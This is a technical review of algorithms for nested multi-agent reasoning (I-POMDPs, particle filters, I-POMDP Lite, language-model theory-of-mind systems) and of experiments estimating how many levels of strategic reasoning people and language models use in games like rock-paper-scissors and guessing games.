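Faster POMDP solvers reduce the time each problem takes but not the number of problems to solve. *Neural Value Iteration* (2025) stores each conditional plan's values in a neural network instead of a list with one entry per state, and uses this method to solve a version of RockSample with over 400 million states. RockSample is a single-agent benchmark about a rover looking for valuable rocks. No I-POMDP solver discussed below handles a problem close to that size.

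### Sampling the beliefs

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz give two reasons I-POMDPs are hard to solve. Beliefs about beliefs take many numbers to describe (the *curse of dimensionality*), and the number of beliefs an agent might reach grows exponentially with the number of turns it plans ahead (the *curse of history*).

Their *interactive particle filter* reduces the first problem by replacing each belief with a random sample of $N$ interactive states, called particles. At level 2, each particle contains a belief held by $j$, which is itself a set of $N$ particles. For each particle, the filter solves $j$'s model, picks one of $j$'s best actions and moves the physical state forward. It then updates $j$'s belief for each observation $j$ might have made, which at level 2 means running the filter again one level down. Finally, it weights the results by how well they fit the observations and draws $N$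 new particles from them.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz timed one belief update in the tiger game on a desktop computer of the time:

| Strategy level | 500 particles | 1,000 particles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 seconds | 0.33 seconds |
| 2 | 2 minutes 23 seconds | 11 minutes 41 seconds |

A modern machine would be much faster, but the ratios are still informative. Going from level 1 to level 2 multiplied the time by nearly 1,000 with 500 particles and by about 2,100 with 1,000 particles. Doubling the particles roughly doubled the time at level 1, but multiplied it by almost five at level 2, where the number of nested particles grows with $N^2$. Even so, the filter was 7 to 15 times as fast at level 2 as a method that covers the space of beliefs with a regular grid.

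With sampling, convergence is no longer guaranteed, because the filter can return different beliefs from the same input. The losses in the tiger game were small. With 1,000 particles at level 1, the worst observed plan lost nothing over two turns and 2.76 points over three. The theoretical bounds for the same cases were 41.5 and 77.6 points, which are far too loose to help a designer choose the number of particles.

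The filter does not reduce the curse of history. In the tiger game, $i$ has three actions and six possible observations, so each turn multiplies the number of beliefs to consider by 18, and by the fifth turn there are over 100,000. The program ran out of memory when planning five turns ahead. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz then had it sample a few likely observations at each step instead of considering them all, which let it plan seven turns ahead. Sampling saved little time in their largest problem, a drone searching a grid of nine sectors for a moving target, because the drone has only three possible observations and a small sample usually includes most of them.

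They also suggest using fewer particles at deeper levels. If the number is multiplied by a factor $r < 1$ at each level, they calculate a total of at most $N/(1-r)$. But they count each level only once, and in their filter every particle carries its own set of lower-level particles. With $N = 100$ and $r = 0.5$, the second level would have 100 sets of 50, or 5,000 particles, rather than the 50 they count. The suggestion could work if particles shared their lower-level sets.

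### Planning for fewer beliefs or fewer plans

Point-based methods address the curse of history more directly. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes the single-agent version, which calculates values only for a representative subset of the beliefs the agent can reach. These methods keep one plan for each chosen belief, so the set of plans does not grow.

An I-POMDP version called I-PBVI also has to restrict $j$'s beliefs, to a chosen set of starting beliefs and everything $j$ could come to believe from there. Hoang and Low (2013) tested it at level 1 in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, on a game with 10 physical states, 3 actions and 8 observations. Planning two turns ahead involved 66,110 interactive states and took about three minutes. A third turn multiplied the number of states by 24, the product of $j$'s actions and observations, and the program ran out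 of memory. The method also depends on $j$'s real starting belief being in the chosen set.

*Bounded policy iteration* limits the size of the policy instead. It represents the policy as a finite-state controller with a fixed number of internal states and repeatedly improves what each state does. If $i$ models $j$ as such a controller, $i$ no longer needs a distribution over all of $j$'s possible beliefs. With the five-state controller described earlier and two tiger positions, $i$'s belief is a list of 10 probabilities. The same substitution works at every level, so beliefs stay small however deep the nesting goes. The designer gives up any behaviour too complicated for the controller. The procedure can also stop at a policy that no small change improves, even though a quite different policy of the same size would be better.

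Merging behaviourally equivalent models, as Zeng and Doshi do, loses nothing that matters for $i$'s choice. The tiger game shows how much it can save. With two turns left, a level-0 $j$ that allows for noise could hold any belief from 0 to 1, but only five plans are ever best for it:

- Below 0.045, it opens the left door.
- From 0.045 to 0.358, it listens, then opens the left door if it hears a growl from the right.
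- From 0.358 to 0.642, it listens twice.
- From 0.642 to 0.955, it listens, then opens the right door if it hears a growl from the left.
- Above 0.955, it opens the right door.

Five models can therefore replace a continuum. The reduction is smaller for longer horizons, because beliefs that lead to the same behaviour over two turns may lead to different behaviour over ten.

### Assuming that the other agent sees everything

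Hoang and Low save much more computation by making a stronger assumption. They assume that the other agent can see the physical state and believes that everyone else can too. The other agent's problem is then a Markov decision process (MDP), with no hidden state to form beliefs about. They nest these MDPs as in a cognitive hierarchy, except that a level-0 agent already responds to an opponent that acts at random.

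Since the state is visible, each agent has one policy at each level, and every higher level can reuse it. Solving level $k$ means solving $2k$ decision problems, so level 4 requires 8 instead of 256. The total computation for $h$ turns is on the order of $kh|S|^2$, which is linear in $k$.

This let Hoang and Low plan for a self-driving car at a crossing with more than 18,000 states. Over 800 crossings, the level-1 and level-2 planners had a lower average penalty for delays and accidents than the level-0 planner. However, the test favours the higher-level planners because the simulated human driver mostly chose the safest response to a car it assumed was acting at random, which is close to the driver model those planners use.

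The crossing is fully visible, so the car needs no beliefs either. For an agent that can't see the state, Hoang and Low combine the two approaches in a method called I-POMDP Lite. The agent predicts the opponent with nested MDPs but plans its own actions with a POMDP. They played it against two kinds of opponent in the 10-state game, one that could see the state and one that could not. Each match lasted 40 turns, and what one player won the other lost:

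| Planner | Turns planned ahead | Planning time | Average score, opponent can't see the state | Average score, opponent sees the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-PBVI | 2 | 177 seconds | 13.3 | −37.9 |
| I-POMDP Lite | 1 | 0.02 seconds | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| I-POMDP Lite | 10 | 24 seconds | 17.4 | 24.7 |

The last column mainly shows how I-PBVI performs when its assumptions are violated, since it assumes an opponent with limited sight. The column before it is more surprising, because I-PBVI does worse there even with the right model of its opponent. Hoang and Low attribute this partly to I-POMDP Lite's longer planning horizon. The horizon can't be the whole explanation, because I-POMDP Lite scored at least as well when it planned only one turn ahead. In a second version of the game with clearer observations, it scored 11.2 to I-PBVI's 5.7 with that one-turn horizon.

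I-POMDP Lite also took about six and a half hours to plan 100 turns ahead in a game with 100 states and 20 observations. I-PBVI couldn't plan even two turns ahead in 12 hours.

The method can't represent an opponent that acts to gain information. Hoang and Low prove that seeing the full state barely changes the values a level-0 agent assigns to its actions, provided that its sensors are accurate, its actions have predictable effects and it is already nearly sure of the state. The tiger game doesn't meet these conditions. A $j$ that could see the tiger would open the door with the prize on every turn. Agent $i$ would therefore expect the tiger to move every turn and would never expect to be more than 85% sure where it was. Starting from 50–50, it would plan to listen forever, even if the real $j$ was listening too.

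### Searching and learning

Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of actions by simulating many random futures. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) describes POMCP, a well-known version for POMDPs. Each simulation starts from a state drawn from the agent's current belief. POMCP records the average reward for each sequence of actions and observations, so it doesn't have to calculate a belief at every step. It favours actions with high averages but adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried. The estimates approach the right values as the number of simulations grows, but a search that stops early may miss rare events that cause large losses.

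In an I-POMDP, the search can sample an interactive state, which includes a model of $j$. It then needs an action from $j$ on every simulated turn, so 1,000 simulations of three turns each require 3,000 actions. If $i$ finds each action by running another search of 1,000 simulations, level 1 alone requires three million simulations. Solving $j$'s model in advance and looking up its actions avoids this, but only if the model is small enough to solve.

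Training neural networks moves much of the computation to before the interaction starts. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) still represents beliefs as particles, but trains a network at each level to propose likely ones. *NestRL* drops the explicit belief update. It trains the policies at each level against a finite set of fixed policies from the level below, and a network learns to summarise the interaction so far in a way that helps the agent respond. Each new level therefore adds a round of training instead of multiplying the work. However, the method loses the guarantee that Bayes' rule provides. The quality of the summary depends on the training, and a partner unlike any of the training policies may produce a misleading one.

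### Language models as a source of nested agents

All the methods so far need someone to write down the states, observations and candidate models. Language models can do much of this from a plain-language description. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses one to answer questions about what people in a story believe or want. The language model generates a few possible values for each hidden mental state and estimates the probabilities that connect them, such as how likely a person with a given belief and goal is to take a certain action. The system then combines these estimates by Bayes' rule. It starts with a simple model and adds variables or earlier events when the answer is too uncertain. For questions about beliefs about beliefs, it uses the interactive states of an I-POMDP.

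On Hi-ToM, a set of questions that require several layers of nesting, AutoToM was right 72.5% of the time. GPT-4o, the language model inside it, scored 50% on its own and 71% with a much simpler method, which prompts it to take the character's perspective. The explicit Bayesian model made a clearer difference on questions that combine text with video, where AutoToM beat the same prompting method by 75.5% to 51% on one test and 81.4% to 47.6% on another. GPT-4o is far behind current language models, so these gaps may not hold for newer ones. Zhang and colleagues also report that the language model sometimes estimates probabilities badly when several hypotheses are similar, and Bayes' rule can't correct these errors.

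AutoToM infers mental states but doesn't choose actions. Hypothetical Minds, a language-model agent that *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) uses for comparison, does both. It stores several hypotheses about its teammate's strategy as short phrases and evaluates them by the behaviour they predict. It then predicts the teammate's next move and picks a complementary action from a list of valid ones. This resembles level-1 planning with a few candidate models, but without an explicit value equation. By contrast, *Belief-State Engine* attaches an exact Bayesian filter to a language model, so far only for a single agent.

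Hypothetical Minds makes up to four calls to the language model per planning step. If it kept three hypotheses and used the same four-call procedure to simulate the teammate under each, a step would take up to 16 calls. A second level of simulation would raise this to 52, and a third to 160. Writing the models in words makes them easier to produce, but the number of calls still grows exponentially with depth unless the agent reuses earlier answers.

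## Estimating how deeply an opponent reasons

Suppose that agents $i$ and $j$ are playing rock-paper-scissors, and both have played rock more often than anything else. If $j$ is at level 0 and follows its habit, it will probably play rock again. A level-1 $j$ expects $i$ to play rock, so it plays paper. A level-2 $j$ expects $i$ to play paper, so it plays scissors. Each level predicts a different action, so $i$ can learn about $j$'s level by watching what it does. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each level $l$ by the probability it gave to each of $j$'s actions:

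$$\Pr(l \mid a_1,\dots,a_t) \propto \Pr(l) \prod_{n=1}^{t} \Pr(a_n \mid l, h_n)$$

Here $a_n$ is $j$'s action in round $n$ and $h_n$ is the history up to that round. Suppose $j$ makes the choice its level predicts 80% of the time and each of the other two choices 10% of the time. If $i$ initially considers the three levels equally likely and $j$ plays scissors, the probability $i$ assigns to level 2 rises from 33% to 80%. If both habits stay the same and $j$ plays scissors again, it rises to 97%.

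The allowance for mistakes is essential because without it, a single mistake by $j$ would permanently rule out $j$'s true level. Most of the models below use quantal response, in which mistakes that lose more utility are less likely.

An I-POMDP agent $i$ can estimate the level of its opponent $j$ with its ordinary belief update. If $i$'s candidate models of $j$ come from several levels, the probability of a level is the total probability of the models at that level. The evidence is weaker when $i$ can't see $j$'s actions, as in the tiger game, where $i$ has to infer them from creaks and silence.

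### Learning the rest of the model

To predict an opponent's action from its strategy level, $i$ also needs the opponent's rewards, beliefs and hearing, which $i$ may not know either. *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs* (Han and Gmytrasiewicz, 2018) extends the interactive particle filter to learn all of these, along with the strategy level, from observation.

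A workshop version of the paper tests the method on the tiger game with a level-1 agent $i$. This agent knows only $j$'s possible actions and observations and that $j$ discounts future rewards. Eight numbers describe everything else about $j$: its starting belief, two probabilities for how the tiger moves, two for what $j$ hears, and the rewards for listening, meeting the tiger and finding the prize. The filter starts with 2,000 random guesses at all eight numbers, and a POMDP solver computes what $j$ would do under each guess. After every turn, the filter weights and resamples the guesses as the original version does, then shifts each number slightly at random so that it keeps trying new values.

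After 50 turns, the average estimate of $j$'s hearing accuracy was 0.82 (true value 0.85), and the average estimates of the three rewards were −0.95, −99.23 and 10.09 (true values −1, −100 and 10). Han and Gmytrasiewicz also measured how often $i$ wrongly predicted the actions of three versions of $j$: one that waits for three growls in a row from the same side, one that alternates between listening and opening a door, and one that always listens. The learned models made fewer errors than fictitious play, which made fewer than the no-information model.

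The predictions are more convincing than the recovered rewards. Multiplying all three rewards by 1.5, to −1.5, −150 and 15, would leave $j$'s choices unchanged. Those values were within the range of the starting guesses, so $j$'s behaviour can't have ruled them out. In the reports NIPS (2018) published with the conference paper, one reviewer asked how the method could learn rewards when nothing $i$ observes depends on them directly, and accepted the reply that rewards are part of each sampled model. The reply explains how the filter can represent rewards, but not how the evidence could determine their scale.

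According to the reviews, the conference version compared models of levels 0 to 3 with fictitious play in the tiger game and in a drone reconnaissance problem. Models of every level beat fictitious play. One reviewer called this the only clear conclusion and criticized the lack of significance tests, while another noted that even these small problems needed 1,000 to 2,000 samples. The experiments therefore support modeling the opponent as having goals and beliefs, but are weaker evidence that the method can tell one level from another.

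### Guessing games

The best-known evidence on people's levels comes from the guessing game. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) reviews experiments that began with Rosemarie Nagel's in 1995. Nagel had groups of 15 to 18 people aim for 1/2, 2/3 or 4/3 of the average guess. Few people began with the equilibrium guess. For a target fraction $p$, guesses clustered near $50p$, $50p^2$ and $50p^3$, which are the guesses of levels 1, 2 and 3 if level 0 averages 50. The guesses of more than 7,500 newspaper readers who later played the two-thirds version followed a similar pattern.

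Camerer and colleagues suggest a Poisson mean of 1.5 steps, which summarizes data from many games and implies that 22% of people are at level 0.

A single guess reveals little about how a person arrived at it. A level-2 player in the two-thirds game guesses 22.2, but so does someone who reasons that no sensible player would go above 66.7, assumes that the others are spread evenly below that, and takes two-thirds of the resulting average of 33.3. This person has eliminated bad options instead of imagining a level-1 opponent. Nagel's data can't distinguish between these two ways of reasoning.

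Costa-Gomes and Crawford dealt with this problem in 2006 by having each of 88 people play 16 different two-person games without feedback. Each player had a separate target and a separate range of allowed guesses. In one game, the first player had to guess between 300 and 500 and aim for 0.7 times the other's guess, while the second had to guess between 100 and 900 and aim for 1.5 times the first's. In the first player's role, the different types guess as follows:

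| Type | Reasoning | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The other guesses 500 on average | 350 |
| Level 2 | The other is at level 1 and guesses 600 | 420 |
| Level 3 | The other is at level 2 and guesses 525 | 367.5 |
| Equilibrium | The other guesses 750 | 500, the upper limit |

The person who eliminates bad options would also guess 420 here, because the second player has no reason to guess below 450 or above 750. In other games in the series, this person and a level 2 player would guess differently.

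With hundreds of possible guesses in each game, repeated exact matches are very unlikely to happen by chance. Costa-Gomes and Crawford found that 43 of the 88 people matched one type's guess to within 0.5 in at least seven games. Of these, 20 were at level 1, 12 at level 2 and 3 at level 3, while 8 played the equilibrium. The results favoured level-k reasoning over elimination. The other people's types are less certain, and Costa-Gomes and Crawford left 33 people unclassified after a stricter test.

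The 35 people who matched a level from 1 to 3 also average about 1.5, but none of them is at level 0. Crawford and colleagues report that models that properly allow for mistakes usually find few or no level-0 players, so the 22% at level 0 in the Poisson model may partly reflect errors. The two approaches can therefore agree on the average level but differ considerably on how many people are at each level.

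### Facing an opponent of known level

In guessing games, the researcher knows neither the player's level nor what the player assumes about the others. Experiments with computer opponents fix the opponent's level, so the researcher can see whether the player adapts to it. In 2002, Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang had 70 people play a sequential game against such an opponent. At first, people tended to treat the opponent as if it reasoned at level 0. When it reasoned at level 1, they gradually learned this.

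*Individual Decision-Making in Uncertain and Large-Scale Multi-Agent Environments* (Doshi and Goodie, 2009) describes a simpler and more competitive version of the game, which Doshi and Goodie ran with Diana Young. The game can end at any of four points, A to D. Each point gives the person some chance of winning, and otherwise the opponent wins. Suppose the person's chances are 60% at A, 40% at B, 20% at C and 80% at D. The person can stop at A or continue to B. The opponent can then stop at B or continue to C, where the person can stop or continue to D.

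A myopic opponent (level 0) compares only B and C. It continues to C because it prefers the person to have the 20% chance of winning there, but the person then moves to D and wins 80% of the time. A predictive opponent (level 1) expects that last move and stops at B. The person should therefore continue from A if the opponent is myopic and stop there if it is predictive.

Of the 24 ways to rank the four outcomes, only this one makes the person's best first move depend on which of the two opponents they face. With any other ranking, a researcher would learn nothing about the person's level from that move.

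Of 162 people, 26 made too many errors in the training games and left the study. The other 136 believed they were playing against another person. Each played 40 games with the diagnostic ranking, mixed with 40 other games, and earned 50 cents for every correct choice. Among the 69 who faced the predictive opponent, about 96% chose correctly in at least 87.5% of the diagnostic games. Only about 17% of the 67 who faced the myopic opponent did so. Most people seem to have started by assuming that the opponent would think ahead, and those who were wrong only partly corrected that assumption over the 40 games.

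Even people who always stopped at A in the diagnostic games had good evidence of the opponent's type. In some of the other games, the person should continue from A in any case, and only a myopic opponent then continues from B, so the opponent's choice at B showed whether it was myopic.

Doshi and Goodie had predicted that people would credit others with deeper reasoning in a realistic, competitive game played for money, though a realistic story about a drone made no difference. Their game was also simpler than Hedden and Zhang's. It was fixed-sum, so players needed only one number for each outcome, because whatever helped one player hurt the other by the same amount. Hedden and Zhang's players had to track two separate payoffs, and their interests didn't always conflict. Goodie told the University of Georgia's news service that people reason recursively "fairly easily and automatically" when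 a game is simple and draws attention to competition.

This explanation is plausible, but the new design changed simplicity, competition and incentives together, so it can't show which of them mattered. The difference also seems to reflect people's expectations more than their abilities. Hedden and Zhang's players could respond to a level-1 opponent once they had learned they were facing one, whereas people in the competitive game expected such an opponent from the start.

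### Fitting an I-POMDP to the players

A later experiment used longer games and added a level-2 opponent, which the researchers called super-predictive. Qu, Doshi and Goodie (2012), in *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, fitted I-POMDPs to those data. The modelled player considers an opponent of level 0, 1 or 2 and updates its belief after each observation. Because people learned more slowly than Bayes' rule implies, the researchers raised the strength of the evidence to a power $\gamma$:

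$$b'(\theta_j) \propto b(\theta_j)\,\Pr(o_i \mid \theta_j)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\gamma = 0$ the player learns nothing. The fitted values were 0.16 for people who faced the myopic opponent, 0.05 for the predictive one and 0.22 for the super-predictive one. At 0.16, a person needs about six observations to learn what a Bayesian learner would learn from one.

A second parameter sets how often the person makes mistakes, and a third sets how often the person expects the opponent to make them. Qu and colleagues compared this model with three others by predicting the achievement scores, which measure how well people chose, in parts of the data left out of the fitting. They give these squared errors for two of the three opponents:

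| Model | Error, myopic opponent | Error, super-predictive opponent |
|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP, opponent expected to make mistakes | 0.0014 | 0.0009 |
| I-POMDP, opponent expected to choose perfectly | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
| Weighted fictitious play | 0.0123 | 0.0082 |
| Random choice | 0.0041 | 0.4502 |

The super-predictive column is strong evidence that people paid attention to the opponent's incentives and not only to its past moves. The myopic column is less informative because people in that group scored about as well as they would have by choosing at random. Allowing for the opponent's mistakes helped significantly only in the myopic group, perhaps because a person who expects a clever opponent can explain a myopic move as a mistake.

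The fit used separate estimates of $\gamma$ and the person's error rate for each type of opponent. It therefore doesn't show that a single set of parameters could predict how the same person would react to a new opponent, which is what an agent would need.

### Language models and people against the same opponents

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 language-model agents with 251 people in two games. In one, rock-paper-scissors, players faced algorithms of level 0, 1 and 2 for 40 rounds each. The researchers used a model called CHASE (Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment) to infer how players tracked the opponent's level.

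In CHASE, a level-0 player tends to repeat its own most frequent choices, with recent rounds counting for more. A level-1 player is certain that its opponent does this, and it plays the best response. Players at higher levels assign a probability to each lower level the opponent might be using, update these probabilities after every round, and respond to the resulting mixture of predictions with some noise. The model has five parameters, which set how fast old rounds fade, how noisy the reasoning is, how strongly the player reacts to evidence about the opponent's level, how much it dislikes losing, and the deepest level at which it can reason. Fitting the parameters to a player's choices also gives a round-by-round estimate of what the player believed about the opponent, which players were not asked to report.

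GPT-5 scored higher than people against every opponent. Its average score rose by about 0.06 points per round with each increase in the opponent's level, while people's fell by 0.03 and the DeepSeek model's fell by 0.23. Asking the DeepSeek model to predict the opponent's choice before each move halved its decline.

CHASE assigned a maximum depth of 3, enough to respond to a level-2 opponent, to 174 of 188 GPT-5 players but only 80 of 184 people. Sohail and colleagues compared the final beliefs of these two groups. Both groups gave the opponent's true level a probability above one third, the chance level. GPT-5 was more accurate at every level, by 0.99 standard deviations against level 0, 0.47 against level 1 and 1.18 against level 2. This lead is more notable because the comparison excludes the people with the shallowest estimated reasoning.

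There are some reasons to be careful with this result:

- GPT-5 could see the last 10 rounds and had no time limit. People had three seconds to choose and had to remember earlier rounds.
- A different model, which adjusts its confidence in each level by a rule of thumb instead of Bayes' rule, explained GPT-5's choices better once the comparison allowed for CHASE's extra parameters. CHASE fitted equally well without that allowance, so the researchers used it to put both groups on the same scale.
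- Each GPT-5 agent played only one opponent, and the researchers combined three agents into one "player".
- Players who adapted to the right level more often didn't score significantly higher, in either group.

The scores don't depend on CHASE, so GPT-5's better play is well established under these conditions, but the claim about its beliefs is less certain. The data are from August to October 2025, so the comparison doesn't cover the much stronger models released since then.

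In the other game, people play employees who choose whether to work or shirk, against a computer employer that chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns money by working when the employer inspects or shirking when it doesn't. The employer algorithm learns from the employee's choices and accounts for its own influence on them. Over 150 rounds, people averaged about 27 points a round and GPT-5 averaged 26.6, which isn't a significant difference. GPT-4.1 averaged only 18.5 because it almost always shirked, but it reached 27.8 when it had to predict the employer's choice first. An employee who tossed a coin would average 25, so even the best players gained little from their reasoning. The game is a harder test than rock-paper-scissors, but it is less useful for telling good players apart.

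Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, also found that language models form models of their opponents, but with a different measure. Groups of three Claude agents played 100 hands of poker, with or without a memory file for notes between hands. A language model then rated the notes on a scale where level 3 means conditional predictions ("when he checks, he's likely weak") and level 5 means notes about what the opponent thinks of the agent. A level-5 note needs only about two layers of nesting as counted in an I-POMDP. Agents with memory typically reached level 3 or higher, while agents without it stayed at level 0.

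The ratings depend on notes that the second group wasn't allowed to keep, which makes the contrast less striking. Of 56 labels that agents gave their opponents in their notes, 55% were directionally correct, which isn't significantly better than chance. An agent can therefore write about its opponent's beliefs without modeling them well, which is a reason to prefer estimates based on play.

### Why a level is hard to identify

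Estimating an opponent's level from play is also difficult because two levels often lead to the same action. If $i$ usually plays rock and $j$ usually plays paper, $j$ will play paper at level 0 out of habit and at level 1 to beat rock, so no number of such rounds can separate the two levels. The same problem occurs at higher levels. If every player is certain that the other is exactly one level below, a level-6 player in rock-paper-scissors does the same as a level-0 player, whatever the two players' habits are.

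Researchers can choose games in which the levels predict different actions, as Costa-Gomes and Crawford did. An agent in the middle of a game can sometimes tell the levels apart by changing its own behaviour. If $i$ switches its habit to paper, a level-1 $j$ will switch to scissors and a level-0 $j$ will not. $i$ may lose some points in the meantime, so the switch is worthwhile only if $i$ needs to know which level $j$ is. Two levels that predict the same action are interchangeable for the next round, but may predict different actions when the incentives change.

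A player's level is also hard to separate from their beliefs about others. A person who continues from A in Doshi and Goodie's game may be unable to imagine an opponent who thinks ahead, or may doubt that this opponent does. In Strzalecki's framework, too, the same choice can come from a limit on the player's own reasoning or from a belief that others reason little. Crawford and colleagues suspect that people mostly stop early because they expect others to, but consider the evidence inconclusive. In *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) propose a way to test whether limited ability is the cause. Their test does not rely on separate measures of ability, such as intelligence tests, which may measure something else.

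Researchers can ask people what they believe about their opponents, but the answers may not match their choices. In an experiment by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker with 14 games, most people stated beliefs close to those of a level-2 player, who expects others to reason one step, but made choices closer to those of a level-1 player, who expects others not to reason at all. Crawford and colleagues conclude that it is risky to assume that people's choices are best responses to the beliefs they state. Records of which payoffs people look up, and of what teammates write to each other while deciding, give more direct evidence of the steps in their reasoning. Both kinds of record generally support level-k models.

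Some players may not be reasoning about the opponent at all. *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* compares models of how children and adults play matching pennies, in which one player tries to match the other's choice. Many players appeared to model the opponent's thinking, but the analysis often classified players as only reacting to the previous round. A researcher who considered only recursive models would still have assigned these players a level of reasoning about the opponent.

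Sohail and colleagues guard against this by including non-recursive models and by checking whether the best-fitting model can reproduce the behaviour it was fitted to. For GPT-5 in the inspection game, the best fit was a model in which the player anticipates its influence on the employer. This model reproduced how often GPT-5 worked and how much it earned, but not how often GPT-5 switched choices. The same type of model fit Gemini best when Gemini had to predict the employer's choice, although Gemini's predictions were worse than chance. The best-fitting level therefore describes a pattern in a player's choices and doesn't guarantee that the player understands the opponent.

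People's estimated levels change from game to game, which is the most damaging finding for the idea that each person has a fixed level. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2012) estimated the same people's levels in two families of games. Levels were fairly consistent within one family, but in the other they were virtually uncorrelated between games, and even the ranking of people from shallow to deep changed. Direct measures of strategic intelligence generally didn't predict levels either. They conclude that level-k reasoning is one of several rules of thumb, and that only some games trigger it.

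Crawford and colleagues, commenting on an earlier draft, reply that the experiment probably lowered the correlations by using simplified instructions and leaving out a test of whether people understood the games. They also argue that a theory remains useful if its parameters vary with the setting. This is a reasonable defence of level-k models as descriptions of a population, since the mix of levels is fairly stable across many experiments, but it helps less with predicting an individual. An agent that has inferred a person's level in one game should treat the estimate as weak evidence of their level in a different game, and begin that game with substantial probability on several levels.

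## Deciding how many levels to model

Even an agent that starts a game by assigning probability to several levels needs a highest level. Doshi and Goodie listed how to choose it "without being arbitrary" as an open question in their 2009 project, one they had not yet begun to work on. Each new level multiplies the number of models to solve, and in some games it makes the agent perform worse, so a designer needs some idea of how much the level will help.

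### Rock-paper-scissors, level by level

Suppose a level-0 player always plays rock, and every higher level is certain that its opponent is exactly one level below. Level 1 then plays paper, level 2 scissors, level 3 rock again and level 4 paper again. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the player in each row scores as follows against the player in each column:

| | Level 0 (rock) | Level 1 (paper) | Level 2 (scissors) | Level 3 (rock) | Level 4 (paper) |
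|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (rock) | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Level 1 (paper) | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Level 2 (scissors) | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Level 3 (rock) | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Level 4 (paper) | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Reasoning at a higher level reliably helps only when the player is right about the opponent's level. A level-2 player beats a level-1 player but loses to a level-0 player, who doesn't reason about the opponent at all. A level-3 player loses to a level-1 player. A level-4 player beats a level-0 player, but only by luck, because it expects a level-3 opponent, who happens to make the same move as a level-0 player.

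A player that isn't sure of its opponent's level can spread its belief over all the lower ones. If a level-2 player puts probability $q$ on level 0 and the rest on level 1, paper earns $q$ on average and scissors earns $1 - 2q$, so it should play scissors only if $q$ is below 1/3. Under the Poisson weights with mean 1.5, $q$ is 0.4, so the level-2 player plays paper, as level 1 does. A level-3 player then expects paper with probability 0.72, so it plays scissors, as does every level above it.

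The next table gives each level's average score against a population with those Poisson shares. In the left half, each player is certain that the opponent is exactly one level lower. In the right half, each player uses the Poisson weights.

| Level | Move, certain of the level below | Average score | Move, Poisson weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rock | −0.12 | Rock | −0.39 |
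| 1 | Paper | +0.09 | Paper | +0.03 |
| 2 | Scissors | +0.03 | Paper | +0.03 |
| 3 | Rock | −0.12 | Scissors | +0.36 |
| 4 | Paper | +0.09 | Scissors | +0.36 |

On the left, a player who climbs from level 1 to level 3 ends up where level 0 started. On the right, no level does worse than the one below it, but the second level adds nothing, the third adds 0.33 points a round, and the fourth adds nothing. A designer who stopped after seeing no improvement from the second level would miss the gain from the third.

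### What extra depth earns in simulations

The players in these tables can't change their level. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) simulated four competitive games to see how much depth helps agents that can. They count depth in orders of *theory of mind*, the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others think. An order-0 agent expects its opponent to go on as before and plays the best response, so it corresponds to level 1 in the tables. An order-1 agent also considers that its opponent may be an order-0 agent, and so on.

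Each order produces a prediction, and the agent mixes them according to its confidence in each. Suppose the agent predicts from the opponent's past moves that the opponent will play rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. The agent also thinks that the opponent expects it to play rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.5 and scissors with 0.1. The opponent's best response to that is paper. If the agent has a confidence of 0.9 in this order-1 prediction, it raises the probability of paper to 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 = 0.93 and plays scissors.

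After every round, the agent loses confidence in any order that predicted wrongly. It gains confidence in a higher order only if that order was right and all lower orders were wrong. This keeps the agent from attributing deeper reasoning to an opponent than the opponent's moves require.

The table shows how agents scored against opponents one order below them. In Limited Bidding, each player has five tokens worth 1 to 5 and bids one per round, so it has to plan which tokens to save. Scores run from −1 to 1.

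| Game | Order 1 against order 0 | Order 2 against order 1 | Order 3 against order 2 | Order 4 against order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Clear lead | Clear lead, slightly smaller | Small lead, and a loss to some slow learners | No lead; the faster learner wins |
| Limited Bidding | Clear lead | Clear lead, smaller by 0.13 | At most 0.1, unless the opponent never learns | No lead |

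Order 3 had only a small lead over order 2 in rock-paper-scissors, and the lead was still small when de Weerd and colleagues tested a version with five moves, each of which loses to exactly one other. This suggests that the lead is not small only because the standard game has three moves, which makes deeper predictions soon repeat shallower ones.

They blame the opponent's own adjustments. An order-2 and an order-3 agent both begin by playing like order-0 agents. Both notice that their order-1 predictions come true and start to act on them, and then the same happens with their order-2 predictions. At that point the order-2 agent can no longer predict its opponent, so it loses confidence in all its predictions and goes back to order-0 play. The order-3 agent adapts to this and becomes predictable again. The order-2 agent keeps switching strategies in this way, so the order-3 agent never gets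 a stable opponent to model.

De Weerd and colleagues also found that in rock-paper-scissors, remembering more of the opponent's past moves seemed to help more than modelling its beliefs. In Limited Bidding, modelling beliefs helped in ways that memory alone didn't.

The value of the first step also depends on how well an agent performs without it. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) describes a game in which two rivals each offer to swap coloured chips with a third player, who takes the better offer or neither. The players need chips of the right colours to cross a board to their goals. When the board, the chips and the goals stayed the same for 1,000 practice games, an agent facing an order-0 rival gained 14.8 points from negotiating at order 0 and 16.8 at order 1. When all three changed from game to game,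 it gained nothing at order 0 and 22.0 points at order 1.

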